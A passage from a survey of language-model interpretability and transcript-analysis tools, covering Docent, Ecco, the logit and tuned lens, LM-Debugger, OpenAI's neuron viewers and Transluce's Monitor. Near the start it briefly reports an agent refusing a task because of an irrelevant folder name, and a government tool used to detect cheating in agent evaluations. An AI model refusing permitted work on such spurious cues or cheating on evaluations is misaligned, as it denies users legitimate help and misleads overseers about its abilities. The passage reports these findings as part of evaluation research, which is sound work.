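In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 68.6% of its attempts at 79 cybersecurity tasks. Docent grouped the reasons the agent got stuck, many of which involved missing software. After Meng and colleagues installed the software and gave the agent internet access, its success rate rose to 78%. Faults in the test environment had lowered the original score, which a table of scores alone would not have shown.

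In another test, an agent running Anthropic's Claude refused to plagiarize a short story after receiving an error message that included the folder name "harmful_tools". When the team removed that name from the message and resumed the run, Claude no longer refused. The edit provides good evidence that the folder name affected this refusal, though a single transcript does not show how common the problem is.

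Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* reports that more than 25 organizations have used Docent. Others, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have built similar tools. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using its own tool to find cheating.

Docent has since moved closer to LIT's use of metrics on subsets. Transluce's *Search and clustering* no longer recommends those two functions as the main way to use Docent. Instead, a coding agent writes an analysis plan, which Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes as a combination of database queries and steps in which a language model reads transcripts. The queries can calculate success rates for each model or test environment, and users can click a result to open the transcript behind it.

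In one comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* recounts how Transluce used Docent to trace the difference to time limits. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one.

Counting time-outs is fairly easy, but many questions about transcripts depend on a language model's judgement. Meng and colleagues say Docent's summaries often contain false positives. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* also warns that a language model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even when there is no real one. It recommends having the model assess each transcript separately, for example by recording how long the agent spent exploring files, and then comparing the results on a chart.

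## Following a language model's prediction in a notebook: Ecco

Ecco is a free Python library that records what happens inside a language model as it generates text, then displays the results in a Jupyter notebook, below the user's code. It follows a single text through the model's layers, whereas the Language Interpretability Tool mostly compares inputs and outputs over many examples. *Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) describes displays that show which input tokens mattered for each generated token, how candidate tokens ranked after every layer, and which groups of neurons fire together.

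### Saliency for each generated token

Most research on saliency for text was about classifiers, which make one prediction per text. A model that generates text makes a new prediction for every token, so each token needs its own heatmap. In Ecco, hovering over a generated token shades each earlier token according to its saliency for that prediction. When Alammar prompted GPT-2 XL for Shakespeare's date of birth, the model produced 1564 as two tokens, "15" and "64", and Ecco could display a separate heatmap for each.

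The score for input token i is:

s_i = ‖g_i ⊙ e_i‖

Here e_i and g_i are the token's vector and gradient, as in the formulas for Sequence Salience, and ⊙ multiplies them element by element. The score is the length of the resulting vector, whereas gradient times input in Sequence Salience adds up the products. If e_i is (2, 2) and g_i is (1, −1), the products are 2 and −2, so their sum is 0 but the length is about 2.8. Ecco's formula keeps opposing effects from cancelling, but its scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a token made the output more or less likely. Alammar chose the formula because it had done well in an earlier comparison on text classification, which did not cover generation.

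Later versions of Ecco offer other attribution methods, including integrated gradients. Libraries.io's *Ecco* page describes a film review that the language model T5 wrongly classified as negative. Replacing "weakness" with "inclination" corrected the classification, which confirmed that "weakness" had affected it.

### Reading a prediction after every layer

To rank candidate tokens by layer, Ecco uses a method now called the logit lens. Alammar credits it to a 2020 post about GPT-2 by a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist. A transformer normally applies its output matrix only after the last layer, to turn the residual stream into logits. The logit lens applies the same matrix earlier:

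1. Run the model on a text and take the vector at one token position after a chosen layer.
2. Normalize the vector as the model does before its final step.
3. Multiply it by the output matrix, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Sort the tokens by logit and list the top ones.
5. Repeat for the other layers.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write this as:

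LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and W_U is the output matrix. Because the stream is a running sum, the model's final vector equals h_ℓ plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, so it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

Suppose a six-layer model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". To keep the arithmetic short, assume its stream has two numbers, its vocabulary has three tokens, and it skips normalization. The output matrix holds (2, 0) for "is", (1, 2) for "are" and (−1, 1) for "door".

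| Layer | Stream | Logit of "is" | Logit of "are" | Logit of "door" | Top token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 | 1 | door |
| 5 | (2, 0.5) | 4 | 3 | −1.5 | is |
| 6 | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | are |

Alammar gave the same words to DistilGPT-2, a small version of GPT-2, and used Ecco to compare the ranks of "is" and "are". The first five layers ranked "is" higher, although the subject, "keys", is plural. Only the last layer ranked "are" higher. Alammar asks why, but the display does not show the reason. Perhaps only the last layer identifies which noun the verb must agree with, or earlier layers may already represent a plural subject in a form that the output matrix does not pick up.

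### Why early layers can mislead

Training fits the output matrix to vectors from the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same information differently. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of vectors from two layers differ more when more layers separate them. The logit lens also leaves out whatever the later layers add on every text. If layer 6 in the example always added the constant (−0.5, 1), whatever the subject, the table would still make it look as if layer 6 had determined the grammar.

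These errors can be large. For the open model GPT-Neo 2.7B, Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's average prediction over many texts with the average final prediction. At most layers the two differed by about 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times larger differed by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token rather than a plausible next one.

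Their correction, the tuned lens, learns a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction, without changing the model. If layer 6 always adds (−0.5, 1), then b₅ can be (−0.5, 1) and A₅ can leave the vector as it is. The tuned lens would then list "are" after layer 5. In tests by Belrose and colleagues, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had much less bias.

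A learned correction might also perform a computation that the model performs only in later layers. If the vector after layer 5 encodes that "keys" is plural, A₅ could use this to raise the logit for "are", even if the model doesn't use it until layer 6. Belrose and colleagues reduce this risk by training the lens to match the model's output instead of the correct answer. They also found that removing the directions that most influenced the lens tended to change the model's output substantially. This is good evidence that the lens uses information the model relies on, but weaker evidence about when the model uses it.

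The tuned lens needs training for each model, although a lens for the base model LLaMA also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model made from it. Many researchers still use the simpler logit lens. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), for example, uses it to find where a model counting characters suppresses the correct answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the logit lens is correlational, so it cannot show that a token listed at one layer had any effect on the output.

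### Groups of neurons in one passage

Ecco also records the activations of MLP neurons for each token and reduces them to a few groups with non-negative matrix factorization, the method used in the Building Blocks interfaces. Alammar's illustration reduces 18,432 neurons to 10 groups. In the paper, he cites earlier work on neurons by Olah and colleagues and thanks Olah for feedback, but does not say that he based this display on theirs.

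In one published example, Alammar factorized the first layer's activations on a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. Ecco draws a small line graph for each group, and hovering over a graph shades the tokens where the group was active. One group fired mainly on pronouns. Others fired at the beginning, middle or end of the passage, which Alammar attributes to neurons sensitive to a token's position.

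The pronoun label comes from a single passage and may not apply to other texts, just as the groups computed for one photograph may not apply to another. The method is also poorly suited to the gated neurons in newer models because it cannot take negative numbers.

Alammar trained simple classifiers to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of BERT's neurons. The classifier for the first layer was right 90.5% of the time, but one trained on randomly assigned parts of speech reached about 81%, so much of the first score could have come from memorizing words. Three layers later, accuracy fell to 84.7%, but accuracy on the random labels fell to about 50%, so this layer gave better evidence that the neurons carry grammatical information.

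### What a notebook gives and what it costs

A notebook user can examine any text with any supported model, while most hosted neuron pages show stored examples from models that someone else chose. Ecco at first supported GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, with saliency only for GPT-2. It later added T5, T0 and users' own models in Hugging Face's format. The recorded activations are ordinary arrays, so a user who notices a pattern can measure it in the same notebook.

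Ecco's results have no permanent web address, so a colleague who wants to check a finding needs the notebook, the model and working versions of Ecco, PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers library. Even then, the generated text may differ, because the main example in Ecco's instructions picks each next token partly at random. A notebook's author can fix this by turning off random sampling and recording the software versions.

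Notebooks also exclude people who do not program. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 13 philosophy graduate students applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B in a notebook. Nine of the ten who finished found behaviour that looked interesting. One student gave the model the pairs "man: woman", "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several middle layers, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student did not know how to draw a general conclusion from this. The code also hindered students even when their questions were simple.

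Ecco is still available but appears dormant. In late November 2026, PyPI's *Ecco* page listed 0.1.2 as the current version and still labeled it an alpha release. The packaging software recorded with that version dates from about the end of 2021, so the release is probably almost five years old. A project directory's *ecco* entry, saved in November 2024, lists the last code change as three months earlier but doesn't describe it. Neither page announces an end to the project. *Interpreto* (2025) describes a newer library for saliency on generated text that also works with Hugging Face models.

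### LM-Debugger: changing neurons as well as reading them

A list of top tokens after each layer shows that a prediction changed but not which neurons changed it. In *LM-Debugger*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) addressed this with a web tool for GPT-2. They cite both nostalgebraist and Ecco, and say they took the idea one step further. For each layer, the tool lists the top tokens before and after the MLP, along with the ten neurons with the highest activations. Clicking on a neuron shows which tokens its output vector promotes.

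For the input "This book is for", the top tokens in a 24-layer GPT-2 moved from what a book might be for to whom it might be for:

| Layer | Top tokens after the MLP |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | example, the, instance, all |
| 10 | the, sale, a, example |
| 15 | sale, anyone, the, ages |
| 20 | anyone, beginners, adults, readers |

The user can also switch any neuron off by setting its activation to zero, or on by giving it the highest activation in its layer. A search box finds neurons by the tokens they promote. GPT-2 ranked "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress" as the most likely next tokens after "My wife is working as a". Geva and colleagues searched for words such as "software" and "engineer" and switched on two of the neurons they found. The top tokens became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer".

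The experiment shows that two neurons can redirect a prediction. But the researchers chose neurons that promote software words, so it is not very surprising that those words became more likely. The experiment also does not show why the model first predicted "nurse". Switching off the neurons that promote "nurse" would have tested that better.

Geva and colleagues also switched on five or six neurons at a time to make restaurant reviews more positive or negative. After "Service in this place is", the positive version continued "a good place to make the right efforts to make". The tone changed as intended, but the sentence no longer describes the service. They present four inputs and do not measure how often the text stays coherent.

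### The LM Transparency Tool and CircuitsVis

LM-Debugger picks out neurons by activation, which can miss the ones that add most to the residual stream. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 9 and an output vector of length 1, and another has an activation of 4 and an output vector of length 3. The second adds a longer vector to the stream, of length 12 rather than 9, but would rank lower in the list.

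Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LM Transparency Tool*, rank neurons by their contribution instead. Their tool, from Meta, starts from a prediction and works backwards, keeping only the attention connections and MLP blocks whose estimated contribution exceeds a threshold. The resulting graph runs from the input tokens to the prediction. Clicking on a point in the graph shows its logit lens reading, and clicking on a block lists its most important heads or neurons. Tufanov and colleagues tested the tool on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

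In one example, OPT-125M completes the end date of a war that began in 1732. The tool shows that an MLP block in layer 10 promotes numbers greater than 32. Tufanov and colleagues say this causes the model to predict a later year, but the tool estimates contributions without changing anything in the model, so a causal claim still needs a separate experiment, of the kind LM-Debugger lets users run. Leaving the model unchanged makes the tool about 100 times faster than methods that replace activations one by one.

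CircuitsVis is a smaller library for building other tools. Each display in Cooney and Nanda's *CircuitsVis* (2023) is a web component, so it can appear on a website as well as in a notebook, where a short Python function calls it. Gerstner and Schütze used CircuitsVis to colour the tokens on GLUScope's pages, and mention Ecco as a library they did not use. By default the displays load their code from the internet, so a notebook may need a connection to show them. As of March 2025, the latest change to the code was in December 2024, according to its index entry, TransformerLensOrg's *CircuitsVis* (2022).

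### Layer readings without code

Several newer tools put the logit lens on a web page. One of them, *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025), also offers a correction for early layers that needs no training. Models such as Mistral use one matrix to turn tokens into vectors and another to turn vectors into logits. InTraVisTo blends the two according to depth, so a quarter of the way up the model, the blend is three quarters input matrix and one quarter output matrix. This helps with early layers that still resemble the input, but unlike the tuned lens, it cannot correct for a rotation or shift specific to one layer.

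Brunello and colleagues used their tool to examine a mistake by Mistral 7B, which reversed 13843234 as 43234381 instead of 43234831. The correct digit, 8, appeared in the output of an MLP block near the end of the model but did not rank first in the final predictions. When they inserted the vector for "8" at that point, the model produced all eight digits in the right order but then added an extra 3. The insertion apparently disturbed what followed the corrected digit, so the experiment only partly supports their explanation.

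Large models need more memory than most users have. In October 2025, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research computing service, opened a public beta of Workbench, a web interface for models with up to 405 billion parameters (NDIF, 2025). By May 2026, Workbench's code included a logit lens tool.

PatchLens, which Lincroft and colleagues designed after their workshop, also runs on NDIF. It draws a grid of top tokens for each of two prompts, and the user can drag a cell from one grid to the other. This copies the vector behind the cell, and the model finishes its calculation with it. In one example, the cell at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower listed "France" first and "Paris" only third. Dragging it into a prompt about the Colosseum still changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", so the vector contained enough information to change the city.

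In a study with 61 non-experts, 21 of the 32 people who used PatchLens wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer, a teaching tool. The study suggests that a simpler interface encourages people to experiment, but tests of what they had learned were inconclusive.

Web tools that run models on a server stop working when nobody maintains the server. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) avoids this by running small models in the user's browser. Unlike a notebook, it gives each view its own link, and a slider moves through versions of a model saved during training. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", Pythia-70M first ranked "Tokyo" highest after 8,000 training steps, but mostly did not between steps 12,000 and 56,000. "Tokyo" came first in only 10 of 38 saved versions. These rankings come from the last layer, where the logit lens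 gives the model's actual prediction, so the problems with early layers do not affect them.

Okada and colleagues also found that compressing the model for the browser could change the display. With weights stored as 8-bit numbers, between 29% and 48% of the top tokens in the last layer of the fully trained model were wrong, depending on the compression method. With 16-bit numbers, all of them matched the original. LensLapse therefore uses 16-bit numbers. It does not yet offer the tuned lens, so its readings from early layers need the same caution as Ecco's.

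## OpenAI's 2023 viewer for GPT-2 neurons

OpenAI's neuron viewer, released on May 9, 2023, had a page for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Each page showed a short description of the neuron, written by GPT-4, and a score for how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Users of Neuroscope and Ecco had to describe neurons themselves, whereas visitors to OpenAI's viewer started with GPT-4's description and used the text examples to judge it.

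The number of neurons prompted the change. A person who spent one minute on each neuron in GPT-2 XL would need 5,120 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. GPT-2 XL has only 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI wanted a method it could apply to models with tens or hundreds of billions.

### Earlier labels for vision neurons

Programs had already labelled neurons in image networks. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, used photographs in which people had outlined and named things such as wheels, windows and grass. It found the areas where a channel was most active and gave the channel the name whose outlines best overlapped those areas. It could only choose from the names in those photographs, so it would have had no label for the high-low frequency detectors in *Zoom In*.

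MILAN, which Evan Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, wrote its own phrases. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain, it looks for the description that has the highest pointwise mutual information with the image regions that activate the neuron:

PMI(d, E) = log [p(d | E) / p(d)]

Here p(d | E) is the probability of description d for the regions E, and p(d) is its probability for image regions in general. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.3 for these regions and 0.1 in general, while "dog noses" has 0.1 and 0.001. The ratios are 3 and 100, so MILAN chooses "dog noses". Dividing by p(d) penalizes phrases that would suit almost any neuron. OpenAI's score had no such penalty, and many of the company's descriptions were too broad.

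### Explain, predict and score

Steven Bills and nine colleagues at OpenAI developed the method for language models. Nick Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, and William Saunders worked out the first version of the scoring. The method has five steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large sample of text and record each neuron's activation on every token.
2. For one neuron, select the five excerpts with the highest activations.
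3. Show GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation, and ask for a short explanation.
4. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and some new excerpts, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The sample contained 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). That is about 3.8 million tokens, while Neuroscope's pages draw on billions. A pattern that occurs once in a million tokens would appear only about four times in the sample.

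The score is the ordinary correlation coefficient:

score = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² · Σ(a − ā)²]

Here a is the real activation on a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" when it comes directly after "don't", and GPT-4 has to predict its activations from one of two explanations:

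| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | Predicted from "'stop' after 'don't'" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| at | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The broad explanation scores 0.56 and the precise one 0.97. Predicting 10 instead of 8 doesn't lower the score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. But if the excerpt ended at "bus", both explanations would score 0.97. Their scores can differ only if the test includes a "stop" on which the neuron is inactive.

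A high correlation also doesn't show that the explanation covers what matters to the model. The team therefore devised a second score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 runs:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron fixed at its average)

If the predicted activations change GPT-2's next-token probabilities by 0.02 and the fixed average changes them by 0.10, the ablation score is 0.8. Ablation scores took a lot of computation, so the team mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute. Atkinson and Feucht report that the team also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. This guarded against explanations that helped GPT-4 make good predictions but meant little to people.

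### What a visitor saw

Cammarata and Saunders did most of the work on the viewer. Cammarata had also worked on OpenAI Microscope, and both sites had a page for every neuron. Microscope therefore likely influenced the viewer, but this is an inference, since OpenAI's contribution statement does not mention Microscope.

Lee and colleagues used the viewer for its explanations, scores and displays of activations on text. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates the method with neuron 131 in layer 5, which GPT-4 had described as responding to citations. Its figure shows the real activations on a Bible-style reference, followed by the predicted ones. Comparing the two helps a reader see where an explanation fails. In the example above, the second "stop" would be highlighted in the predicted version but not in the real one.

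The viewer displayed stored activations, so visitors could not test a neuron by typing in their own text, such as "bus stop". Programs could download the data for each neuron, and Garde and colleagues list explanations for both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL. Accounts from 2023 describe people browsing the pages and reading the explanations. They do not mention any way to rate an explanation or propose a better one, although the viewer may have had such a feature. Neuronpedia's game let players do both in summer 2023.

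The team also grouped the explanations by topic. According to OpenAI, it converted each explanation into a vector, clustered the vectors, and had GPT-4 name the clusters. This helps readers find neurons related to a subject without knowing their numbers, but a neuron with a wrong explanation ends up in the wrong group.

### Most explanations scored poorly

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and described most of these neurons as not very interesting. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted about 1,700 such neurons in the released data, roughly 0.6% of the total. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores were mostly in the early layers.

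Typical scores were much lower, averaging 0.147 in layer 10, even though half of the test excerpts strongly activated the neuron. Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure for neurons chosen at random from every layer, using a weaker model to make the predictions, and got an average of 0.12.

OpenAI also paid contractors to write explanations, which scored better than GPT-4's. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports that the human scores were low too. GPT-4's limits were therefore only part of the problem. Jeff Wu, who led the project with Saunders, told TechCrunch that some neurons are active on five or six different things with no discernible pattern, while others have a pattern that GPT-4 could not find (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*).

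One way the team raised the scores was to have GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples, then revise its explanation using the neuron's activations on them. For the neuron that responds to "don't stop", a good counterexample would be "bus stop". Scores also improved, though slowly, with more capable explainer models. But they fell sharply when the model under study was larger, which was discouraging because the method was intended for large models.

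The largest gain came from explaining directions in activation space instead of single neurons. The team started with a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it, and then adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched those predicted from the explanation. After several rounds, the average score was 0.718, higher than the scores of about 98.5% of neurons. Because the procedure optimizes the score directly, a high score is partly guaranteed and does not prove that GPT-2 uses these directions. But the result fits the idea that concepts are often spread over many neurons.

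OpenAI itself described the method's main limits. A short phrase may not be able to describe a neuron that has many meanings, or one that represents something people have no word for. The explanations cover what activates a neuron but not what effect the neuron has. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. Because each explanation describes only a correlation, even a high-scoring one could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

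### Testing the best explanations

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the explanations with scores of at least 0.8. For each, they had GPT-3.5 list words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them in sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large collection of text for places where the neuron fired, and checked whether the explanation covered them. This gave two measures:

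precision = cases where the text fits and the neuron fires / all cases where the text fits

recall = cases where the text fits and the neuron fires / all cases where the neuron fires

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not on "herself".

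Huang and colleagues show how an explanation that is too broad can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five excerpts with high activations and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%, so the mistake will almost always go unnoticed. EleutherAI, a research group, makes the same criticism and says that the score is biased towards recall.

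The low precision is strong evidence against the descriptions, since the test words came from them. The recall figure may be slightly too harsh, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas GPT-4 had seen only the excerpts with the strongest activations and had been asked to explain those. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that OpenAI had tried including weaker activations in the prompt, but this lowered the scores. The drop may reflect the scoring method more than the quality of the explanations, because half of the scoring excerpts were also top examples.

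One remedy is to generate the test texts from the explanation, as Huang and colleagues did. In SASC, another 2023 method, a language model writes texts that fit the explanation, and the score is how much more strongly the neuron responds to them than to unrelated text. For the explanation "the word 'stop'", many of these texts would contain "stop" without "don't", so the broad explanation would score badly.

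### Do the described neurons affect the output?

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identify neurons that the model uses. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activations of some neurons with their activations on the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023. If those neurons encode the year, the model's answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

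They ranked the neurons in three ways and changed larger and larger shares of them. On most tasks, the neurons with the best-scoring explanations about the concept had no more effect than neurons picked at random, though explanations about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons ranked by how selectively they fired on the relevant words had much more effect than those picked by explanation or at random. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

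The comparison shows that GPT-2 had neurons that influenced these answers, and that GPT-4's descriptions were a poor way to find them. Huang and colleagues found no single neuron that could change an answer alone, and they doubted that neurons were the right unit to explain. Arora and colleagues later found single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that could switch an answer from a capital to a state, so that doubt may not apply to every model and task.

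Huang and colleagues also object that the explanations are often too vague to be wrong. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", and a reader cannot tell whether this includes pasta or flour. They suggest a more exact medium, such as a programming language. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had raised a different problem with words in 2018, arguing that they lose details a picture would keep.

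People don't necessarily notice these problems when they read a neuron's page. In the study by Lee and colleagues, five of the researchers rated explanations from 1 to 5 while looking at the activations in OpenAI's viewer. GPT-4's explanations averaged 4.4 with OpenAI's original prompt, but explanations made the same way for similar neurons averaged only 0.23 when scored by how well a model could use them to predict activations. The weaker predicting model probably explains part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the raters judged the explanations against displayed examples, which show little about where the neuron stays inactive.

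The study mainly aimed to simplify the prompt. OpenAI's list of tokens and activations averaged 2,338 tokens per neuron. Lee and colleagues instead gave the model the plain text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, which averaged 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3. With GPT-4, the two prompts did about equally well, so the shorter one mainly saved money.

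### Could outsiders reproduce the data?

OpenAI released its explanations, scores and code, but these were not enough to recreate everything in the viewer. One researcher complained in a 2023 online discussion that the example notebooks did not work, and that the code fetched stored neuron data from a server without showing how OpenAI had produced it.

Only one person made this complaint, and part of the problem could be solved. GPT-2's weights are public, so anyone could record its activations on new text, and Lee and colleagues adapted OpenAI's explanation code. The scores were harder to reproduce. The scoring method requires the probabilities that the predicting model assigns to its possible answers, and OpenAI's API did not provide these for GPT-4, so Lee and colleagues had to use GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct instead. An outsider could therefore check whether an explanation was right, as Huang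 and colleagues did, but could not rerun the calculation behind its published score.

### Transformer Debugger

In March 2024, OpenAI released Transformer Debugger, a set of tools for investigating why a small language model, mainly GPT-2 Small, gives a particular answer. Eight of the 2023 paper's ten authors worked on it. A user can ask why the model chose one token over another, see which neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder features contributed, and switch some of them off to see what changes. This requires no code (InfoQ, 2024).

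Its neuron viewer kept GPT-4's explanations but added evidence that the 2023 method had lacked. It displayed examples from several ranges of activation, so users could see whether an explanation also fit weaker activations. Gerstner and Schütze say it also listed the tokens that best matched a neuron's input and output weights, along with related neurons, apparently chosen for their similar weights.

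The output tokens give some evidence about what a neuron does, the subject of OpenAI's caveat. If a neuron that fires on full stops mostly promotes capitalized words, it probably helps to start the next sentence. If its output tokens have no pattern, it may instead pass information to later layers. Switching the neuron off tests either idea more directly than reading its output tokens does.

OpenAI's release note thanks Johnny Lin, who made Neuronpedia, for contributing to the design of the explanation simulator, which predicts activations. Lin's contribution is documented, unlike any influence from Microscope, which the viewer resembles. By then, Lin had built the first version of Neuronpedia with OpenAI's data and code, so each project had influenced the other.

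### The 2024 viewer for sparse autoencoder features

Three months later, OpenAI moved from neurons to learned features. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) announced a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4, and autoencoders for GPT-2 Small. OpenAI also released another public viewer, where each feature's page showed documents that activated it. One highlighted feature responded to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

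Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, tried the viewer on the day of its release. Its homepage listed some interesting features and had an "I'm feeling lucky" button that opened a random one. Willison's favourite was feature 5140, which seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and passing information to the Admiralty. Learned features can apparently be as puzzling as neurons, though someone looking for amusing examples is likely to pick an odd one.

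The viewer covered only 65,536 of the features, about 0.4% of the 16 million. It also showed activations on the Pile instead of GPT-4's private training data, so a feature's page could omit the kind of text that the feature mainly responds to.

A year after introducing a score to check whether interpretations were valid, OpenAI acknowledged that it still had no good way to do so and that many features had no clear pattern. The autoencoder also lost information. When OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through it, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

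### What is still online

OpenAI's 2023 announcement is still online, but the neuron viewer may no longer load. Atkinson and Feucht were recommending it to their students in December 2024. It is also unclear whether the 2024 viewer still works, but Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* lets visitors browse and search OpenAI's features for that model and test them on their own sentences.

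If the original sites disappear, researchers can compute new pages for GPT-2's neurons and features, because the model and its autoencoders are public. OpenAI published examples of GPT-4 features but kept that model private, so outsiders could not recreate those pages, which are their only evidence about the features.

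## How Transluce's Monitor combines older parts with new ones

Monitor is a web interface for talking to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B while inspecting and changing the model's MLP neurons. OpenAI's 2023 viewer described every neuron in GPT-2 XL, but users could not see which neurons were active on their own text. Monitor picks out the neurons that seem to matter in the user's conversation and summarizes them in words. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, released Monitor on October 23, 2024, the same day it published a letter introducing itself and promising open-source tools for auditing AI systems.

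### From a question to an edited answer

Transluce's best-known demonstration asks Llama whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. Language models often chose 9.11 at the time, and Steinhardt, in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk from December 2024, used the same mistake to present Monitor. A session has four steps:

| Step | What goes in | What the software computes | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
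| Rank | The conversation | Each neuron's normalized activation, or its attribution to a chosen output token | The neurons that stand out |
| Describe | Those neurons, with the sign of each activation | Nothing new; it looks up a stored description | A phrase for each neuron |
| Group | The phrases | A vector for each phrase, then clusters of similar vectors | Groups such as September 11, gravity and Bible verses |
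| Edit | A typed query, such as "Bible verses" | The neurons whose descriptions best match the query, with their activations set to zero | A new answer from the altered model |

Ranking by raw activation would favour neurons that simply run on a larger scale than others. Monitor therefore divides each activation by an extreme quantile for that neuron, which is a value the neuron goes beyond only very rarely:

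normalized activation = activation on this token / extreme quantile for this neuron

Suppose neuron A has an activation of 2 and an extreme quantile of 10, while neuron B has an activation of 0.6 and an extreme quantile of 0.5. LM-Debugger, which ranked neurons by raw activation, would put A first. Monitor divides each activation by the neuron's extreme quantile, which gives 0.2 for A and 1.2 for B, so it puts B first. B is the better lead for a user puzzled by one answer, because B is almost never this active, while A often is.

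An unusually active neuron may still have no effect on the answer. For example, neurons for the September 11 attacks could fire just because "9.11" is in the question. The user can rank neurons by attribution instead, which multiplies activation by gradient as the Building Blocks interfaces did.

### Two descriptions for every neuron

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. They are gated, so each needs one description for its positive activations and another for its negative ones. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that activates most positively on phrases such as "eastern sierra" and "east coast", and most negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest. Patel and colleagues also describe positive and negative activations separately when they label neurons in attribution graphs.

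Of Monitor's parts, the database of descriptions most clearly derives from earlier work. Choi and colleagues say their method builds on OpenAI's, and they thank Steven Bills and William Saunders, who had worked on the OpenAI method, for feedback. Both methods use the same basic procedure of explaining, predicting and scoring. Choi and colleagues took their example texts from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web pages.

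Choi and colleagues gave the explainer texts with the strongly activating tokens marked, instead of texts with a number after every token. They credit this format partly to Lee and colleagues. They also changed the number of attempts. For each sign of each neuron's activation, a version of GPT-4o-mini that they had trained for the task writes 25 candidate descriptions, and the software keeps the one with the highest score.

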